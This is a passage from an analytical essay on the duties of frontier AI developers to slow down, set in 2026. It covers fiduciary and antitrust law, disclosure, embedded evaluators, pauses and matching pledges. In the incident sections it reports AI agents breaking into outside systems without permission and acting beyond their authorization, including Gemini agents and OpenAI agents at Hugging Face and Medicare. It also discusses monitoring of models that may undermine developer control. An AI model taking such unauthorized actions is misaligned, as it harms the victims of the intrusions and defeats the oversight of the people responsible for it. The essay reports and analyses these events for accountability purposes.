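However, Scanlon's principles are about what the speaker will do, and Pichai was talking about everybody. It is also hard to find anyone who relied on him. Trump and Johnson had other reasons for not regulating AI.

One reply is that when the head of Google talks about all of humanity, he is partly talking about Google, and that the duty to take care applies before anyone has been harmed. But this duty isn't very demanding, because Pichai could fulfil it by warning plainly that Google will compete at full speed until someone stops it. His remarks to Kantrowitz about Google's commitment to the frontier came fairly close to doing so.

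Reliance matters more when a company has made a specific commitment. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised adequate safeguards whatever its competitors did. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job because of that promise has a stronger complaint than any of Pichai's listeners. Anthropic can answer that it announced the change and gave its reasons. That may satisfy the principle about preventing loss but not the stricter one about assurances.

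### "Someone else would build it anyway"

Developers have several defences for staying in the race even if these arguments are sound. The most familiar is that leaving would change nothing, because another company would build the same systems.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. At first, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. Later, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry.

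In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a case in which two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes nothing worse by itself. By this reasoning, neither Google nor OpenAI can excuse its part in a harm by saying that the other's actions would have caused it anyway.

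It is less clear what an AI developer should do if a competitor is certain to carry on. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates the work, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and do it faster. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse, since people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Anthropic's argument for being at the frontier is roughly the argument for George taking the job, which is that someone less cautious would otherwise do the work.

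Whether taking it helps depends on who the replacement would be. Suppose one of the five careless developers in the earlier example closes.

| What happens after one developer closes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody replaces it | 34% |
| An equally careless company replaces it | 41% |
| A company twice as dangerous replaces it | 48% |

The excuse also works only if replacement is almost certain. If there is an 80% chance that an equally careless company would replace the one that closes, closing still reduces the risk of catastrophe by 1.3 percentage points on average. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that reduction would save more than 100 million lives in expectation.

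So the excuse holds only for a company that is clearly more careful than its likely replacement, and each company judges that for itself. It is weaker for Google than for a small start-up because Google is harder to replace. Few others could match the chips, data centres and research staff that make it valuable at the frontier.

In November, four non-profit groups made a similar argument when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco to block the companies' development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, a digest of other outlets' reports, quotes their complaint that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products as "inevitable". The groups want the companies to pause until safety measures catch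 up.

Their complaint also uses executives' past statements about the danger as evidence against them. If that works, other executives will have reason to be less frank than Pichai was with Fridman, and the public will hear fewer of the warnings that a correction depends on.

### Seeing the danger first

In October 2026, Pichai gave a more positive reason for staying at the frontier when he said that a company there sees new capabilities earlier and can prepare for them. He was explaining why Google competes, but his reason can easily become an argument about safety, since people can't guard against a danger they don't know about.

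Kantrowitz then asked Pichai what he could see coming. Pichai described groups of agents that would work for people all the time and said it felt like "a moment of infinite possibilities". He mentioned no dangers in that answer. Google may still see some, but seeing them early protects the public only if the company tells someone who can act.

Competing at the frontier also makes the dangers arrive sooner. Pichai said that AI agents already help Google's researchers with parts of model development, although he thought the company was "pretty far" from AI that fully improves itself. He also said that Google's developers had made much faster progress since they began using Argon. When one company speeds up this way, the others have to keep up, and society has less time to correct course.

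Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous capability would arrive in 36 months if Google left the race, and that governments would find out only when it arrived. If Google stays, the capability arrives in 30 months, but Google notices it three months ahead and tells the government. Society gains three months of specific warning and loses six months of general preparation. That is a good trade if the response is to fix vulnerable software, but a bad one if the response has to wait for a new law or a new president.

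Pichai's optimism makes the second case more relevant. He expects humanity as a whole to make the correction, which would be slow, so he should value the six months highly.

Seeing problems early is a good reason to let somebody examine the most capable models before their release. Government testers or outside evaluators with access to the developer's systems can do that. Safety researchers may also need a frontier model to experiment on, but it doesn't have to be one their own employer built to beat its competitors.

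### Duties to shareholders

A chief executive might reply that he is spending other people's money. Alphabet's directors owe loyalty and care to its shareholders, who expect a profit. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies that are thinking of slowing down together, lists these fiduciary duties among the legal risks.

American courts rarely enforce such duties in the way this defence requires. In the best-known case, *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), Michigan's supreme court made the Ford Motor Company pay a large dividend and said that a business exists mainly to make a profit for its shareholders. But the court refused to interfere with Henry Ford's plans for expansion, because judges aren't business experts. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally respect the decisions of directors who are informed, honest and free of conflicts of interest.

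An Illinois court applied this rule in 1968 to the Chicago Cubs, the only team in major league baseball without floodlights. A shareholder argued that night games would bring in more money. The club's president allegedly thought of baseball as a daytime sport and worried about the effect of night games on the neighbourhood. The court wouldn't overrule him. If directors may turn down ticket sales for reasons like these, they can surely delay a model that might cause a catastrophe.

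Pichai already uses this freedom when he gives up cloud revenue for frontier research. He could also give up revenue to slow down, provided he can explain how this serves the company. That shouldn't be difficult, because a catastrophe would destroy the shareholders' investment.

Directors can also be sued for neglecting safety. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The directors of an AI company might face a similar claim if they made no effort to monitor a risk that their own chief executive had called high.

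Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm have even less of an excuse, because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. They still face pressure from investors, though. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that Anthropic was planning a share sale that could value it at about $1.4 trillion. People who buy at that price will want rapid growth, and managers may fear a falling share price more than a lawsuit.

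Even a strict legal duty to maximise profit would not settle the moral question, because shareholders can't give a manager permission to do something they have no right to do themselves.

### The antitrust suit

Competition law is a more serious defence, because it can make joint restraint illegal. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*).

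The subscribers claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through their executives' public statements on 12 September, and that a slowdown makes the subscriptions less valuable. They also point to the statement the companies' employees signed in July. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the subscribers acknowledge that AI may be dangerous.

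The plaintiffs object only to the alleged agreement among the companies. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI* quotes their claim that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't object if a company decides by itself to slow down for safety, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law.

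This is close to what the Supreme Court held in 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price because it thought cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings. The court ruled that an industry can't justify suppressing competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the engineers' case as a reason not to balance safety against lost competition. Most of these experts opposed an exemption for AI companies, although many wanted clearer government guidance. The Chamber, which lobbies for business, did not name them.

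AI companies have nevertheless approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, as Koenig (2026) reported in early October in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

Competition officials have been sceptical too, but they don't think safety work needs special treatment. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, as saying the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. He also mentioned a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks, but Mondaq points out that it doesn't necessarily cover an agreement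 about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

A company unsure whether the Justice Department would challenge its plans can ask before it acts. The department has again invited such requests since July, according to Lent and Schwartz (2026) in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*. But in August it withdrew a letter it had issued in response to such a request in 1987, so a favourable answer may not last, and a favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

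The subscribers' case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the subscribers opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let it separate. That decision did not settle whether the companies agreed to anything, or whether an agreement would have been illegal. The subscribers may struggle to show that Google slowed down at all, since it announced its strongest model 12 days after they sued.

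Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for continuing to race. It allows Google to slow down alone, as the subscribers accept. American courts have held since 1961 that competitors can jointly lobby the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

### Stopping alone, stopping together, or working for a rule

The duty to work for a common rule is the easiest to defend. It follows from Rawls's duty to help create just institutions, and none of the four defences counts against it. If someone else would build the same system anyway, a company has reason to want a rule that binds them too. It can campaign for that rule without losing its early view of new capabilities, its shareholders can bear the expense, and antitrust law protects the campaign. A pessimist at the head of Google would also have this duty, but it is harder for Pichai to argue that it is futile.

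The duty to stop if others do is also fairly secure. Fair play supports it once a fair rule exists, and most of the defences are weak by then because competitors are no longer racing ahead. Pichai's optimism makes the duty harder for him to avoid. In an assurance game, a company has good reason to be careful once it thinks its competitors probably will be, and Pichai can hardly expect all of humanity to align except the other frontier developers. He can reply only that the time hasn't come yet, and then he owes people an explanation of how they will know when it has.

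Competition law also makes this duty the most dangerous to carry out in private. A developer could publish its own conditions for slowing down and ask a government to set the common terms. But even public statements carry some risk, since the subscribers in the suit rely on them as evidence of an agreement. A developer therefore has another reason to prefer a law.

None of the four arguments establishes a general duty to stop alone. A careful company that leaves the race may be replaced by a worse one, in which case staying could be the better choice. But a company must stop if it can't make its own system acceptably safe, just as a chemical plant must shut down a leaking tank even if the plant next door is leaking too. This duty holds whatever anyone forecasts. Whether it applies to Pichai depends on how much of the risk he apparently called "pretty high" comes from Google's own models,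 and he has not said how much does.

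## What the duty would require, and what the firms have done

A developer can claim for years that it is working towards a common rule, and nobody can easily prove otherwise. The claim is worth more when it comes down to things an outsider can check. Five measures would cover most of what a correction needs from a developer:

1. Name in advance the evidence that would make the company slow down.
2. Report incidents and test results quickly enough for others to react.
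3. Let outsiders verify what the company says.
4. Keep the ability to stop, and leave time before the next step.
5. Make a conditional commitment that competitors can match.

A company can take the first four steps on its own. By December 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all promised steps like these. They had completed much less than they had promised, and the most ambitious arrangements were only weeks old.

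### Saying beforehand what would count

Pichai expects humanity to act together if the risk turns out to be high. Somebody has to judge when the risk is high, and a company that waits until there is trouble to make that judgment will make it with billions of dollars at stake. Almost any incident has a reassuring explanation, such as a badly configured test. A company will find it harder to settle for such an explanation if it has already announced, for example, that it will stop training whenever its agents attack an outsider.

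All four companies have published safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But reaching a threshold usually commits the company to better safeguards, not necessarily to slower development. Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached several of its thresholds, and it still opened the model to the public after 13 days, presumably because it thought its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI, however, says it paused in August and September because it needed time to meet its own standards. In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce, but Meta itself would decide when that was the case.

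Amodei makes the broadest promise. He believes it is possible to build AI safely and says of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic would notice if he were wrong. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise like this unless the promise specifies what evidence would make the company stop.

Companies can also move their thresholds. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, because the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic still had not published a full definition of the fourth level. Anthropic replied that it had revised the 2023 policy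 in October 2024, and that its current policy said which capabilities would trigger the fourth level. But in 2023 Anthropic had also promised tests to give early warning of those capabilities, and the current policy did not describe the tests in detail.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework, argues that AI changes so fast that a binding promise can tie a company to something that no longer helps safety. This is a good reason not to commit to a particular remedy years ahead. A company could still promise in advance that if specified evidence appears, it will stop work for 30 days while it publishes its reasons for continuing.

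### Telling people in time

If alarm drives the correction, people have to become alarmed while they can still act, which requires up-to-date information.

Google's record of publishing test results was poor in 2025. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published the model's first safety document, a short model card, about three weeks later. In the meantime, a Google executive told TechCrunch that the company had tested the model, but regarded the release as experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, including one to be open about how it assesses risks. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

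Calling the release experimental is a weak defence, because anyone with a free account could use the model within a week. But Google wasn't unusual. Critics found Meta's safety information on Llama 4 just as thin that April, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Google's 217-page report on Argon was a great improvement.

Reports of incidents are more urgent, and all three companies known to have had serious incidents in 2026 were slow to report at least some of them. In May, agents running on Gemini entered systems without permission. Google confirmed the intrusions in September, after a press report. If it had disclosed them promptly, governments and other developers would have had a warning about two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. When Kantrowitz brought up the Gemini agents with Pichai in October, neither mentioned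 the delay.

California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines critical incidents narrowly, so it may not cover the Gemini intrusions, but four months is much longer than either deadline.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in the same month and let outsiders investigate. But it delayed telling Australia about another breach, in which its agents got into Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and a government can't look for damage from a breach it doesn't know about. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The public shouldn't have to learn that number from a lawsuit, and no court has tested it yet.

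In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence that its models had bad goals. According to Zvi, it later walked the letter back. The letter shows how easily a company can find a reassuring explanation when it has not said beforehand what would count as a warning.

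The best-known incidents of 2026 did not involve Meta. From outside, it is hard to tell whether Meta had none or reported none.

Companies do need some time to disclose a breach. They may not notice it for weeks, and describing an open security hole helps attackers. But these are reasons to stagger disclosure, telling the victim first, then the government, and the public once the hole is closed.

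### Letting outsiders in

A government that suspects the companies' motives, as Vance does, won't act on their word alone, and competitors won't slow down on it either. The most ambitious answer so far is embedded evaluators, outside experts with lasting, employee-level access to a developer's systems. Amodei committed Anthropic to them on 12 September without waiting for anyone else. The same day, Altman called this "a great idea" and promised that "we will do the same", Hindustan Times reported.

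Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six people from METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, now had company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval, and Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of model design.

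UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may publicly describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

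OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside groups. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out the terms. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training.

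| Evaluator and host | Size or scope | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Tools like those of the company's risk teams; publishes without approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to and can withhold some information; Apollo may explain these limits publicly |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
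| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments | Access by agreement, narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis during training | "Deep access", mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics said at once that this wasn't what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule is a serious weakness because the employees most worth hearing from may be those OpenAI wouldn't approve.

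OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other staff. The assessors do get substantial access, including to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and praised the choice of partners, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI had linked the programme to the White House accord, which requires less than the pledge.

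A few days later Zvi wrote that Anthropic wasn't giving full employee-like access either. Both companies have trade secrets, which are expensive and awkward to protect from people with that kind of access.

An earlier METR review of Anthropic, separate from the embedded programme, shows what outsiders can add. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. The news was unwelcome because Anthropic's chief executive had just called for a slower pace and the company was about to sell shares, but Anthropic let METR publish it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter piece by Tech Trenches, notes, however, that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

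Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and might have shown others how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Both reasons are believable, but because the same redactions protect the public and Anthropic's lead, readers can't tell how much was redacted for the public's benefit.

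Access also achieves little without enough people to use it. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers had a total of six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

Neither Google nor Meta appears to have matched the pledge. Both signed the White House accord, and Pichai told Kantrowitz that independent evaluators were a natural next step for the industry. Infobae notes that when Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay in September, he did not commit Google DeepMind to giving outsiders access. Instead, he again proposed a standards body that would test models before release.

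One advantage of such a body is that the developer wouldn't choose its own examiners. But a tester who receives a model 30 days before its release learns little about what the model did inside the company months earlier. An evaluator embedded at Google in May might have heard about the Gemini intrusions long before the press did.

### Keeping the ability to stop

Correction takes time even after everyone agrees it is needed, and meanwhile a developer can make choices that nobody can undo. The clearest example is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because the developer can't recall the copies other people make. Meta did this for years with its Llama models. Open weights let outsiders study a model freely, which helps verification, but if someone later discovers that the model is dangerous, copies will still be in circulation.

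A developer can also move on to the next model before anyone has understood the last one. Anthropic has done the most to slow the move to its next model. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining it by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model gains its basic abilities from huge amounts of data.

Amodei said that Anthropic paused pretraining for six weeks because it had decided that the next generation required better alignment and security "than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay. A duty to make one's own systems safe requires a developer to wait like this when its protections aren't good enough for the model it is about to train, whatever competitors do.

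The delay has exceptions. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continues inside Anthropic and will make up some of the lost time. The company also released new versions of two existing models on 9 November. But it has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and it now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

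METR's finding gives a rough idea of how much six weeks is worth. If progress has doubled in speed, a year's worth now takes six months, and society has lost 26 weeks of preparation time. A complete six-week stop would give back a little under a quarter of that. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, so the share could be anything from a half to about a sixth. The real figure is lower because some research continues.

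Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the delay. Tech Trenches objects that the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. One good reason to believe in the delay is that Anthropic had listed it among the risks to investors in its share prospectus on 26 October, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. METR's team could settle the matter by reporting what Anthropic's computers did between November and January.

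WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the news. Index funds also had to buy the stock then, so the essay may not explain much of the rise. Still, the rise is little evidence that shareholders won't tolerate a short delay.

Anthropic is also adopting a waiting period, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt. The rule is an experiment, and the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose. If outside evaluators need 60 days to test a new model properly, the 14-day rule would let the model help build its successor for 46 days before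 they report.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has also paused work after things went wrong. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company suspended some training and its external hacking tests of unreleased models after the incidents it disclosed in July. Fortune (2026) said the two companies now seemed to be competing to look the most careful, while trying not to slow down so much that customers would leave.

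Google's restricted launch of Argon made outside users wait, but Pichai has not described any wait before Google's own developers could use the model to help build its successors.

### How a matching pledge works

These steps place some burden on a careful company, and longer delays would place a much heavier one. A matching pledge addresses the fear of bearing that burden alone, because each firm signs a promise that takes effect only once a stated set of firms has signed.

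In the earlier example, precautions cost a firm 3 units and are worth 2 to every firm. With four firms instead of five, a firm that takes precautions alone loses 1, and if all four take them, each gains 5. The table shows what happens under two versions of the pledge.

| Firms that sign | All four signatures needed | Three signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four | Each gains 5 | Each gains 5 |
| Three | Nobody pays and nobody gains | Each signer gains 3; the firm that refused gains 6 |
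| Two or fewer | Nobody pays and nobody gains | Nobody pays and nobody gains |

When the pledge needs all four signatures, signing can't leave a firm worse off. If any other firm refuses, the signer owes nothing, and if all the others have signed, its signature raises its own gain from 0 to 5. But a single refusal cancels the pledge. In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches wrote that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would never slow down.

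Lowering the requirement to three signatures removes the veto but rewards the firm that refuses, which gains 6 instead of 5. The three signers still gain 3 each, so they might accept that. But if the firm that refuses also takes 4 units of business from each signer, the signers lose 1 each and would have done better without the pledge. A pledge that leaves a firm out works only if the signers lose little business by being cautious, or if a government can bind the firm that refused.

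Verification matters because a firm can sign a pledge and then cheat. If three firms pay and the fourth only pretends to, the fourth gains 6 units instead of the 5 it would gain by paying. If the pledge collapses and leaves everyone with nothing whenever inspectors catch a cheat early, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught is above one in six. But if the cheat can also take 4 units of business from each of the other firms, it gains 18, and that chance has to be above 72%. Occasional audits might be enough in the first case, but in a fierce race the firms would need something like evaluators working on site.

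Anthropic pledged unconditionally to give embedded evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI matched the pledge within hours, which is a success for Amodei's idea of a race to the top. But the text was vague and the two companies had not agreed on what employee-like access meant, so OpenAI's version turned out to be narrower. A promise that others can match has to state who gets access to what, for how long, and who decides whether the company has complied.

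By December, the four companies had not signed a matching pledge to slow down. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scheme in which a developer pauses if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others pause related work once notified. They resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. The simplest version is voluntary and depends on public pressure.

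Infobae found that the leaders from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI who called for a slower pace in September all treated slowing down as a future possibility. Anthropic has since acted alone with its six-week delay. The safety frameworks' clauses about competitors don't amount to a matching pledge. A secretive rival can keep Anthropic's main clause from taking effect, and Google's clause lets it do less without committing it to do more. OpenAI asks other developers to join it in putting human control ahead of building superintelligence, but it has set no threshold, date or penalty.

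Pichai should find this kind of pledge easier to sign than most people would, because he expects humanity to align, in which case the other firms will sign too and the pledge will take effect. Google would have no obligation if he is wrong and one of them refuses. To reduce the antitrust risk, Google could ask the government to hold the signatures.

A firm should take the measures that would put it at little competitive disadvantage, even if its rivals refuse to. Google, for example, would lose little of its lead by telling a victim about a break-in or by saying what evidence would make it stop.

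### The record in December 2026

| Measure | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence named in advance | Capability thresholds, but no stated condition for slowing down | Thresholds; paused to meet its own standards | Thresholds; a general promise to stop | Said in 2025 that it would stop at a critical risk it couldn't reduce |
| Prompt reports | Late in 2025, full for Argon; four months to confirm the Gemini intrusions | Quick about Hugging Face, late with Australia | Disclosed three incidents in July, from tests going back to April | Thin on Llama 4; no major incident known |
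| Outside verification | Outsiders tested Argon; no known embedded evaluators | Limited pilot with four groups | METR working inside since October | Promised an external auditor under the White House accord |
| Time before the next step | 13 days of restricted access to Argon | Several pauses | Six-week delay under way; 14-day rule announced | Cannot recall the open weights it has released |
| Matching pledge | None; framework may depend on others | Promised to match Anthropic's evaluators, partly did | Conditional commitments that are easy to escape | None known |

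Independent judgements of this record are scattered. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. None of the four got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The grades predate the incidents, pauses and embedded evaluators of 2026.

Later assessments of Anthropic differ. Zvi reports that METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Tech Trenches reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. But METR was judging the risk from particular models, and a company whose models are judged low-risk can still contribute to a dangerous race.

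Several of the promises will soon be easier to judge. If both began in mid-November, Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI should end around the turn of the year and Apollo's four months around March. In January Amodei has to decide whether Anthropic's security is good enough to start pretraining, and METR will have people on site when he does.
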